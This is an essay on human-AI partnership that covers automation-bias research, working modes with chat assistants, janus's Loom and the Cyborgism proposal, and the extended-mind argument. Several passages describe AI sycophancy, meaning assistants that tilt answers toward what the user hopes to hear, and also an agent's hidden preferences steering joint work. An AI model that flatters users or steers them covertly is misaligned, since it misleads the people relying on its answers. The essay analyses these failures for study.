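# Working jointly with an AI: how human-AI partnerships fail in ways that software tools do not

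## What it means to work jointly with an AI rather than use a tool

Human-AI collaboration is work to which a person and an artificial intelligence system both contribute. Often their contributions stay separate, as when a person writes a letter and a program corrects the spelling. In other work they alternate over many exchanges, each building on the last, until nobody can cleanly divide the result into the person's part and the machine's. Researchers often call this "cyborg" working. A *pair* is the person and the AI considered as the unit that produces the work. A pair has a *sustained partnership* when the two partners' contributions alternate over many exchanges and context carries over from one exchange to the next.

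An analyst has six weeks to write a market report for a heating equipment maker that wants to know whether to start selling heat pumps in a neighbouring country. Suppose first that she works with an ordinary spreadsheet with no AI assistant built in. She types in sales figures, writes a formula for annual growth and gets a number. If the number is wrong, the error is in a figure or the formula, and she can click through the cells until she finds it.

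Suppose she instead works with an AI assistant for the same six weeks. In week one she asks for an outline, entering a rough guess of 12% yearly growth so she can start drafting. The AI returns the outline with a suggestion she hadn't asked for, which is to divide the market by building age instead of by region. She likes the idea and reorganises her data. In week three she questions the 12%, and the AI gives several reasons for thinking it plausible. By week six she has forty pages and would struggle to tell the client which ideas were hers. The AI suggested dividing the market by building age, but she chose that division, altered it and framed every later question in its terms.

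The spreadsheet and the AI both require human skill. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) groups chain saws, word processors and stethoscopes as "collaboration tools", which multiply a person's abilities only if the person brings the expertise, and a spreadsheet fits that description too. One difference is initiative. The spreadsheet does nothing until the analyst enters a formula, whereas the AI suggested a way to divide the market unprompted. Weiss's *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes initiative (whether the AI waits for human input or acts on its own) from autonomy (how independently it operates, and on how large a task). A program that compiles sales data all night because the analyst told it to has a lot of autonomy but no initiative.

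The AI also carries context forward. Its draft in week four reflects what she wrote in week one, including offhand remarks and mistakes. A spreadsheet keeps old data too, but a stale number stays in a visible cell, while a stale assumption in a conversation can affect sentences anywhere in the report. The AI also influences what the human wants to write. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes *iterative dialogic* writing as composition in which each AI response shapes what the person intends next, whereas a lesser aid would only help her carry out a plan she already had.

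An AI can also argue for its output. When the analyst doubts the growth rate, it gives her reasons in words, as her colleagues do when they want to persuade her, whereas a wrong spreadsheet cell comes with no argument for it. The output also adapts to her. If she writes tersely and likes firm recommendations, the replies tend to become terse and firm, so two analysts with the same data and the same AI may end up with different reports. The company that makes the AI can also change it in the middle of the job. An update in week four might make it object less often, with no visible sign of the change. Spreadsheet makers issue updates too, but an update that altered the sum of a column would count as a bug.

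### Language models, assistants and agents

The analyst's AI is a language model with some software around it. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of tokens x₁ to xₙ is therefore a product:

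P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, to increase this product for the texts in a very large collection.

A model with only this training is a *base model*. If the analyst types "How fast is the heat-pump market growing?", a base model may answer. It may also list nine more questions, as though the first had come from a survey, or write the opening of a news article, because these are plausible continuations too. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good replies, collect ratings of its own replies from people or other models, or reward it for solving tasks with checkable answers, and they adjust the parameters to make well-rated behaviour more probable. The model acquires an assistant's character, including a tone, a readiness to answer and a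 tendency to refuse some requests. It also acquires habits, some of which its developers did not intend.

An ordinary conversation does not change the model's parameters. The software sends the earlier exchange to the model along with each new message, and some products also store notes from past sessions and insert them into later ones. In week six, the assistant "remembers" week one only in the sense that its input includes text from or about that week. It adapts to the analyst in largely the same way, because the preceding text affects which continuations are probable. The maker can change the parameters, or the standing instructions that its software places before every conversation.

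A chat assistant produces a reply and stops. An *agent* is an AI system that selects actions towards a goal and can carry out several steps without an instruction for each. Usually the software runs a language model in a loop: the model outputs an action, such as a web search or a file edit, the software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model selects the next action. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) distinguishes three levels of collaboration. As a tool, the AI handles bounded subtasks under tight instructions. As a partner, it also contributes to exploration and refinement under human supervision. As an autonomous agent, it plans and coordinates the work, and humans mainly supply goals, constraints or success criteria. The same model can serve at all three levels, so they describe how the work is divided more than the model itself.

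### Who selects what, and who determines how

Even when people use the same AI for the same task, they hand over very different amounts of the work. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment. They worked from invented interview notes and business data and wrote a memo to the chief executive (Walsh, *3 ways to use AI*). Nobody told them how to use the AI. From nearly 5,000 recorded interactions, the researchers developed a scheme based on who selects what needs to be done and who decides how to do it.

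| Way of working | Who selects what | Who determines how | What the analyst would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg working | Human | Largely the AI | Decide that the report needs a demand forecast, then develop it with the AI over many exchanges |
| Centaur working | Human | Human | Ask the AI for a growth formula and do the calculation herself |
| Self-automation | AI | AI | Paste in all the data, ask for a report and send it on |
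| Empty in the study | AI | Human | Receive a list of tasks from the AI and choose her own methods |

The cyborgs, 60% of the consultants, used the AI at every stage. They assigned it personas, broke the problem into modules, pushed back on answers and pointed out contradictions. The centaurs, 14% of the consultants, made the most accurate recommendations. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one centaur who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth between two years, then used the formula in Excel. The self-automators, 27% of the consultants (the figures are rounded), put the whole job into one or two prompts, and 44% of them submitted the output unchanged.

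The finished document may not reveal which mode the person used. Candelon and colleagues point out that a self-automator who accepts the first draft and a cyborg who accepts the twentieth can look identical in data on acceptance rates. The difference shows only in the record of the exchange. People can also change modes. The experiment covered a single task, but an analyst with six weeks could begin as a centaur, work as a cyborg through the middle and self-automate the last chapter just before the deadline.

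No consultant worked in the fourth combination, in which the AI selects the tasks and the human decides how to do them. Candelon and colleagues explain this by saying that professionals who give up control over what to work on tend to give up control over how to do it as well. That may be right, but the study's design made any other result unlikely, because the researchers had already fixed the assignment and a chat model responds only when prompted. An agent that planned the market report and sent the analyst to interview heating installers in whatever way she thought best would be an example of the fourth combination. The writer Cory Doctorow's "reverse centaur" is similar. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI* quotes his definition, a human "conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine", though such a person often has no say over how to do the work either.

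### From symbiosis to cyborgs

The idea of a partnership with a computer is much older than language models. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it and gives that insect its food. Licklider contrasted this mutual dependence with the "mechanically extended man" of earlier machinery, where the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criterion. He also described the reverse case, large automated systems in which the remaining people did whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate, and said these were not symbiotic either.

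Licklider complained that the computers of his day solved only problems that somebody had formulated in advance, and he wanted help with the formulating too. When he logged his working hours in 1957, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. A closely coupled machine could take over those chores and also turn up flaws in a line of reasoning while the reasoning was still forming. He expected that in many operations the human and machine contributions would blend so completely that one could hardly separate them in analysis. His example was a decision for which the man and the computer both find relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests the course that the man's intuition already favoured. The analyst in week six is in much the same position. Licklider added that humans would set the goals,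 "at least in the early years".

Two years later, Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, imagined an architect working at a screen with a computer he called a "clerk". The architect sketches a building on a hillside, and the clerk redraws the view, retrieves catalogue data and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart studied the whole arrangement, which he named the H-LAM/T system: a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he has Training. He divided its processes into those that run entirely inside the human, those that run entirely inside the artifact, and composite ones that draw on both. Writing a complicated memo consists almost entirely of composite processes, even with pencil and paper. Engelbart attributed the added intelligence to the system as a whole.

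Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces a sixty-year dispute to these two texts, with Licklider treating the computer as a colleague and Engelbart treating it as a tool. The contrast is useful but a little too simple. Licklider did write of thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, but he reserved goals, hypotheses and evaluation for the human and gave the machine a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising patterns. Although Engelbart's clerk takes orders, he credited intelligence to the combined system, which hardly describes a plain tool.

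People began using "centaur" and "cyborg" to describe work with language models in 2023, in connection with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of Boston Consulting Group staff that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published that September. "Centaur" was already used in chess for a human who plays together with a computer. Ethan Mollick, one of the study's co-authors, explains in *I, Cyborg* that centaur work keeps a clear line between person and machine, like the line between the human torso and the horse's body, while cyborgs blend the two. The definitions spread quickly, and Ma was quoting them on his personal website by 17 September 2023. "Cyborgism", a proposal from the same year for using AI to extend researchers' own thinking, is a separate idea.

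Mollick's test and the two-question scheme can classify the same person differently. An analyst who argues with the AI over every paragraph but chooses every method herself is a cyborg on Mollick's description, because she has blurred the line between person and machine. Under the two-question scheme she is a centaur, since she determines both the "what" and the "how". The two questions are the better guide to who is in control, and accounts of failure in these partnerships diverge over control.

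### Two kinds of failure and four views of the AI

Some failures come from a model's *dispositions*, which are stable tendencies to respond in a certain way across many situations. The term doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the response less accurate. A single flattering reply is weak evidence of sycophancy. A fairer test would submit the same fifty forecasts to the model twice, once as the analyst's own and once as a competitor's. If the model reliably praised the forecasts more when they were presented as the analyst's, it would have the disposition, even if some of its replies showed no flattery.

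A *structural failure mode* comes from the way the work is arranged, and it can occur even when neither member malfunctions. The 12% growth rate, for example, entered the report in week one as a guess. The AI drafted a chapter on demand that assumed it, then a chapter on factory capacity that fitted the demand. When the analyst questioned the figure in week three, the AI drew its reasons from those two chapters, which supported 12% because they had been built on it. The AI had kept the document consistent, as the analyst had asked, and she had checked a doubtful figure against the rest of the report, as careful analysts do. The AI could have asked where the number came from, and the analyst could have looked further afield, but the arrangement had no step that brought in evidence from outside the conversation. A model that wasn't sycophantic could fall into the same loop, so training away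 sycophancy would not be enough to prevent it.

If the client enters the market because of the 12% figure and loses money, the explanation of what went wrong depends on which of four main views one holds about what the AI is.

- **The tool view:** the AI is a piece of automation, and the analyst failed as operators of automation often do, by accepting its output without enough checking.
- **The extension view:** the AI can extend the human's own thinking, and the trouble began when the analyst stopped steering, that is, determining the direction in which the joint work developed.
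- **The agent view:** the AI is an agent with dispositions of its own, and these pulled the report towards a conclusion that the analyst had not chosen and might not have noticed.
- **The system view:** human and AI form one system, and the error arose in the loop between them, where an inspection of either one alone could miss it.

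## The view that the AI is a tool and fails as automation fails

On the tool view, we need no new theory to explain the analyst's 12% growth rate. Automation means giving a machine a function that a person used to perform, and engineers and psychologists had spent decades studying how it goes wrong before chat assistants came on the market. They would call the analyst's readiness to accept the machine's output *automation bias*. If they are right, a firm that wants to protect its analysts from bad AI output can learn a good deal from chemical plants and airliners.

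### What automation leaves for the human

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automating a plant can make its operator's job harder. Designers commonly believe that operators are unreliable and that a good design eliminates them. But designers make errors too, and those who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person every task they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

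Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, whereas a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots the other way. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the system may handle the controls like a beginner. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

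An operator's knowledge also fades without use, because people recall best what they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Whether AI users lose skill in this way is an empirical question. Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to respond to an alarm doesn't have that time.

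Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could no longer keep effective visual attention on a display where little happened. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

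Bainbridge also found a deeper problem in plants that use a computer because it can weigh more variables than a person, and faster. The operator can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to say whose decision to accept when the two differ. She called the operator's task impossible. One remedy is to make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient.

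An analyst who pastes in her data, receives forty pages and has to approve them is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator. The comparison is looser for cyborg working, because the half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, while a cyborg's screen keeps changing and she keeps acting on it. Bainbridge also addressed that case, writing that operators who follow a computer's advice respond more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent".

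### Misuse, disuse, abuse and surprise

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four kinds. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that the operator monitors badly or makes biased decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

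*Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers, but Parasuraman and Riley thought that the common cause was false alarms, which designers invite when they ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000. The alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of the checks where nothing is the matter. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

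P(fault | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

About ten in eleven alarms are false, even though the alarm is "99% accurate" by either measure. An operator who learns from experience to ignore the alarm is acting sensibly, but will also ignore it when it is real.

*Abuse* is the fault of designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards. The operator's role becomes a by-product of whatever the machine does. The leftover tasks Bainbridge describes are a clear example. Abuse also encourages misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may result from a planning decision made years earlier.

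Operators can also lose track of what a machine is doing while it works as its designers intended. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) described such cases as *automation surprises*, in which a crew is surprised by what an aircraft's automatic flight system does or fails to do. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces how a surprise develops. A pilot enters an instruction that would be right in one mode while the system is in another, or the system changes mode by itself in response to its sensors and earlier inputs. The aircraft is then going to do something other than what the crew expects. The displays show the mode, but crews generally notice the mismatch only from the aircraft's behavior, for example when it flies past the point where it should have begun its descent. That may leave little time to recover. In Woods and Sarter's paraphrase,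 pilots ask "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

The risk is greatest when the automation does something the user hasn't just told it to do, the user doesn't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An AI agent that edits an analyst's files for an hour while she is at lunch can easily meet all three conditions.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, an autopilot may keep the aircraft level by making larger and larger corrections. The crew learns of the problem when the autopilot nears its limit, and takes over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. Woods and Sarter point out that a human pilot at the controls would have mentioned the effort.

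The table lists the ordinary failures this research implies, each with an everyday example and an invented counterpart from the analyst's work on this or a later report.

| Failure | With an ordinary tool | With the analyst's AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Steady error | A bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy | The AI uses the same outdated conversion factor in every energy calculation |
| Misuse | A driver follows the satnav onto a closed road | She cites a source that the AI supplied and never opens it |
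| Disuse | A cook takes the battery out of a smoke alarm that toast keeps setting off | After several groundless warnings about her sums, she skips the correct one |
| Abuse | A shop installs self-service tills and leaves one employee to deal with every jam and rejected coupon | Her employer has the AI draft ten reports a week and gives her an afternoon to check them |
| Lost practice | A cashier can't work out change when the till breaks down | After a year of AI forecasts, she can't tell when one is implausible |
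| Failed vigilance | A guard misses an intruder after hours of empty corridors on a screen | She misses the one wrong figure in a long run of correct tables |
| Mode error | Someone types a password with caps lock on | She believes that web search is on, but the AI answers from its training |
| Silent compensation | A thermostat keeps a house warm despite an open loft hatch, until a cold night when the boiler can't keep up | The AI fills a gap in the sales data with estimates, and the chapter reads smoothly |
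| Added work at the worst time | A car's navigation screen asks the driver to confirm a new route in the middle of a junction | An hour before the deadline, the AI asks six questions about the structure |

None of the entries on the right requires the AI to have a character, and most suggest familiar repairs. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than "overautomation." An assistant could show whether it has searched the web or which figures it has estimated as plainly as a keyboard light shows when caps lock is on.

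### Supertools or teammates

If AI fails as tools fail, perhaps developers should build it as a tool and describe it as one. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued for this. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he rejected the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and told designers to aim for high levels of both. Tong illustrates the idea with a digital camera, which measures light and steadies the image automatically but leaves the photographer fine control over the picture.

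Shneiderman calls such systems "supertools" and asks people to stop portraying AI as an autonomous teammate. One of his reasons, quoted in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), is that the teammate metaphor seems to encourage designers to copy human abilities when they could exploit what computers do differently. A spreadsheet, for example, is useful partly because it recalculates ten thousand cells at once instead of working the way a bookkeeper would.

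His other reason is that he wants design to clarify who is responsible. A human colleague who puts a bad number in a report can lose her job, or her firm's insurer may have to pay, but an AI has no job or money to lose. If the analyst tells her client that she and the AI wrote the report together, she seems to shift part of the blame onto something that can't bear it. On the supertool view, people and companies hold all the responsibility. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) observes that this view limits machines' power to make decisions, relieves them of any responsibility, and conflicts with the demand for increasingly autonomous systems.

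The argument is a strong warning about language, but it doesn't show what the AI is. Someone can call a sheepdog a working partner and still hold the farmer liable when it bites a walker. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* describes critics who argue that a teammate of humans need not be human. Woods and Sarter, whose cockpit research supplies much of the tool view's evidence, themselves wanted automation to become more of a "team player". They meant that it should make its difficulties visible and accept direction partway through a problem. Shneiderman could probably accept both goals under another name.

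Tool language can also obscure responsibility. When Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of breakdowns between crews and automation, some answered that the system had "performed as designed" and that the human behaviour was "erratic". People who see the machine as only a tool may be tempted to call every accident misuse and blame the user. In *AI enters the exam room*, Schellmann (2026) reports that nurses still carry the risk when AI alerts misfire. Anyone who follows Parasuraman and Riley in taking the tool view also has to examine the roles of the maker and the manager.

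Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case about whole societies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still count as "normal" in their sense. They contrast this view with utopian and dystopian forecasts, which tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). According to a course page from Aalborg University, they argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control.

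*AI as Normal Technology* argues that seeing AI as normal leads to fundamentally different conclusions about how to mitigate risk than seeing it as humanlike. On this view, the analyst's firm would work on testing, training and clear liability before speculating about the assistant's character. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan also stresses the gap between models and products, since evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. However, the thesis is mostly about how fast AI changes societies and who can govern it. An assistant could still flatter its user, as no electric motor does, even if AI spread as slowly as electricity did.

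### Nurses with good and bad predictions

If the tool view is right, an AI that has no personality and doesn't converse should still be able to mislead trained people. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested something close to this in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers describe the study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

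The AI was an early-warning algorithm. Participants saw no AI output, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, the patient's vital signs with AI annotations marking relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

The nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well the nurses distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. If they had rated emergencies three points above other patients on average without AI, a 100% fall would erase that gap, and a larger fall would mean they were more concerned about the patients who were safe. The researchers report that nurses who saw misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

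These were often cases that nurses without AI handled easily. The algorithm did poorly where the nurses did well, so the two looked complementary, but its bad predictions cancelled the nurses' advantage. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Follow-on analyses suggested that the nurses couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the AI's output changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and they don't attribute the results to laziness or a conscious decision to defer to the AI.

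This is probably the best evidence from modern AI for the tool view. Nobody persuaded or flattered the nurses, yet they disregarded much of what they knew after seeing only a percentage. The evidence is limited, though, because about 97% of the participants were students and the cases were records rather than patients. The largest losses also came from the worst predictions, so they don't show how much harm the tool would do in ordinary use.

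A different warning system did well over a year of ordinary use. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* describes a trial of CONCERN, an algorithm that looks for signs of decline in nurses' notes. The trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters in 74 clinical units, about half of them with the system, which lowered the risk of death by 35.6%. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, patients monitored by CONCERN were also roughly 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care, which suggests that staff acted on its warnings. But a tool can save lives on average and still badly mislead nurses in the cases it gets wrong, which is why Morey, Rayo and Woods want evaluators to examine good, mediocre and poor predictions separately.

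### When the error depends on who is asking

The hardest objection to the tool view is that a chat assistant's error can depend on what the user hopes to hear. A thermometer that reads half a degree high does so whether the nurse hopes to send the patient home or fears an infection. Similarly, every nurse who opened a given chart with predictions switched on saw the same percentage.

A simplified model shows why this matters. Write an instrument's reading as

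reading = truth + b

where b is a fixed error. One comparison with a known standard reveals b, and everyone can subtract it from then on. For an assistant that leans towards its user's hopes, the model needs another term:

answer = truth + b + k × h

Here h is how far the user's wording leans one way, and k is how strongly the assistant follows. A tester who asks neutral questions sets h to zero, so she measures b correctly and certifies the assistant as accurate without learning anything about k.

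The extra term also makes the analyst less likely to notice an error. A faulty instrument is as likely to give her a disappointing number as a pleasing one, and people recheck disappointing numbers. When k is above zero, the error favours the answer she hopes for, so she has less reason to check it. Asking again in the same hopeful words will not expose the error, and a colleague who shares her hopes may get the same answer. None of the ordinary failures in the table works quite like this. The closest familiar case is a search engine, where someone who types "why heat pumps are booming" will find pages that say so. But those pages existed before the search, and a sceptic who typed the same words would find many of the same ones, whereas the assistant writes its answer for the analyst after weeks of reading about what she wants.

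A defender of the tool view can accept all of this and call k a product defect. A car that pulls to the left is still a tool, and its maker can fix the fault through a recall. Sycophancy comes from training that the maker controls. The maker can measure it by submitting the same forecasts under different names, retrain the model or change its instructions, and send the correction to every user at once. On this view, the company is responsible for detecting the error because it can test for it, while the analyst could hardly be expected to notice an error that matches her own hopes.

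The reply is a good one, but the repair is harder than a recall. Engineers can search conventional automation for surprises before anyone flies with it. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* describes both the system and the operator's understanding of it as machines with a finite number of states, and uses a program to look for any sequence of events in which the two diverge. Nobody has a comparably short description of a language model in its sixth week of conversation with an analyst, so its maker has to test sample conversations and hope that they resemble hers. Morey, Rayo and Woods similarly warn in AI Frontiers that every test misses some weaknesses and that a patch can introduce new ones. They would put more effort into helping professionals recognise and recover from the failures that remain.

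The corrected product's behavior is also hard to specify. The analyst wants the answer to change when she mentions that her client makes boilers, but not when she mentions that the client hopes for good news. Both facts reach the model as text in the same conversation, and the maker has to train it to use one and disregard the other.

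## The view that the AI can extend the human's own thinking

An assistant's tendency to favour the answers its user hopes for is hard to fix, because it comes largely from the training that made the model an assistant. On the extension view, the human can avoid this problem by using a model that never had that training and providing all the direction herself. In *Cyborgism*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Nicholas Kees and janus (2023) argued that a person can then use the model almost as a part of her own mind.

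The name janus is a pseudonym. The two wrote for researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. They wanted to speed up that research without creating AI that humans might lose control of. Their reasoning also applies to a market report.

### A second set of preferences

The argument starts from Kees and janus's picture of thinking as a journey through a mental landscape, made up of many small moves. What makes something an agent is that its preferences influence some of those moves. Each influence has little effect alone, but preferences favor the same direction at many critical points, and together these influences steer the thinking toward a particular destination. If the analyst brings an agent into her work, its preferences start to affect the route alongside hers. This does no harm while the two sets of preferences agree. But the AI's preferences are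 hidden in a neural network, so she may not notice when they diverge from her own.

Kees and janus call a base model a *simulator* and think it has no such preferences. It treats the text so far as something that has already happened, and will probably continue a gloomy market report gloomily and a cheerful one cheerfully. It won't choose a less likely sentence now to steer the report towards a particular conclusion ten pages later. They concede in a footnote that the model may lose some accuracy because it also spends computation on tokens further ahead, but deny that it steers the text towards those tokens.

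If base models add no preferences, the human can supply all of them. In *Cyborgism*, a cyborg combines human and artificial thought, but only human preferences coordinate the thinking. The human must be "the only one steering", not just the more powerful of the two. This standard is much stricter than the one for cyborg working, in which the AI largely determines how the human does the task.

Kees and janus also thought that the traits that make a base model a bad assistant could be useful to someone who steers it.

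| Trait of a base model | Trouble for someone who wants an assistant | Use for someone who steers |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | It drifts away from the question | The analyst can take a line of thought anywhere without resistance |
| Weak hold on the long thread | It forgets what the report is for | She can replace the context and get a fresh look at the problem |
| No fixed situation | It doesn't know today's date unless the text includes it | She can have it write as a sceptical installer, or from an impossible premise |
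| High variance | Many outputs are poor | She can discard those and keep a rare good one |

Developers generally treat these traits as faults and train them away. The essay objects that these repairs are steps towards autonomous agents, and that they often greatly narrow what a user can get out of the model. It also rejects the compromise of an "oracle" that only answers questions, because an oracle needs nearly all the same abilities as an agent: trying to answer well, keeping track of a long chain of reasoning, knowing the current facts and avoiding mistakes.

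### Loom and the method of choosing

The essay's main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that janus built for writing with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Loom arranges text as a branching tree, whereas an ordinary chat window shows a single conversation. The user requests several continuations of a text, picks one, and repeats the process from there. She can return to any earlier point to start another branch, and she abandons a branch if the model makes a mistake or drifts off topic. Loom can also colour each token by how likely the model rated it.

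The idea came from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that in 2020 was the only public way to use GPT-3. janus noticed that the model's first continuation was usually far worse than what it could write after enough retries, and so made a web app that fetched up to a dozen continuations at once. The stories improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced that AI Dungeon had installed a stronger model, or that the model was learning from the sessions. Neither was true, and janus came to attribute the improvement to the choices made between continuations. Like the analyst in week six, who couldn't tell which of the report's ideas were hers, janus had trouble separating the human's contribution from the machine's, and mistook human steering for an improvement in the model.

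In the method janus settled on, which janus calls manual iterative rejection sampling, the user generates multiple continuations, keeps one, continues from it, and chooses again, usually within a paragraph. The number janus generated depended on how soon a good enough one appeared, and ranged from fewer than 5 on average to more than 100. Most of the time janus typed very little, perhaps the first half of a sentence or a single word. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages and its longest branch to about 300, or about 3% of the text.

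A person can get their own ideas into a text surprisingly well by choosing among passages that an AI writes. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, janus says that the ideas in one essay were mostly janus's own, or too similar to be a coincidence, although janus "wrote almost none of the words". But choosing the most interesting passage doesn't ensure that it is true. Richard Kennaway, who read an essay that janus was defending, complained that it contained fake hyperlinks and a fake quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman. Such inventions may matter little in janus's own work, which uses the models mainly to stimulate the imagination and deliberately exploits what they make up, but an analyst can't put invented sales figures in a client's report.

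### How much direction a choice can supply

When the analyst steers by picking one of N continuations, her choice carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A choice among 8 carries at most 3 bits, and a choice among 100 at most 6.6. Her choice carries less if someone who knew her could have predicted it.

Suppose that the most useful idea for her chapter on demand is that the neighbouring country has too few trained installers, so sales can't grow by 12% a year however many people want a heat pump. The model produces this idea with probability p in each continuation. If she draws n independent samples, the chance that at least one of them contains it is

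P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per sample | 8 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a base model produces the idea in 1% of samples, eight samples will probably miss it, and a hundred will probably include it, with a 63% chance. If post-training cuts the rate to 0.1%, a hundred samples include the idea less than one time in ten, and the user needs a thousand to get the same 63% chance. At 150 words each, even a hundred samples give the user 15,000 words to read to find one paragraph.

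These probabilities are invented, and post-training could just as well make a good idea more common. But janus almost always used base models because their variety makes selection worthwhile. In a reply to janus, the writer Gwern Branwen made a related complaint about an automatic version of the method, in which software ranks the samples by the model's own probabilities. He reported that it had improved GPT-3's base models a lot, but that nobody could reproduce the improvement with models trained on human feedback.

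Loom does better than the table suggests because its user chooses repeatedly. Suppose the model raises the subject of labour in 10% of continuations, and 10% of the continuations from there reach the installer shortage. Sampling the whole passage sixteen times would produce the shortage at least once 15% of the time. Sampling the first step eight times and then the second step eight times would produce it 32% of the time, provided the analyst sees that the paragraph about labour is worth following. The effect grows with the length of the text, since twenty successive choices among eight continuations can pick out one path from about a billion billion.

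She can choose a promising step only if the model generates one and she recognises it. If all eight continuations assume 12% growth, she can choose the best written one without adding anything about growth. She could type in a sentence about installers, which can carry far more information than a choice among eight, but only if she has already thought of installers. At any one branching point, then, she selects from what the model generates. In the essay's appendix, janus comes close to admitting this, reporting being able to constrain any feature of the text, but only so much at once.

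### Otto's notebook

Kees and janus meant the comparison with a part of the mind literally. They suggest that the brain contains a predictive model similar to GPT, which people already "prompt" when they imagine what an absent friend would say, or suppose that a plan has failed and ask themselves why. A language model could then serve as a second predictive model outside the head. They warn that they know very little about the brain and call the resemblance to GPT their most tenuous claim.

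A better argument comes from philosophy and doesn't depend on how the brain works. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head. In their main example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to know. He decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory works normally, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

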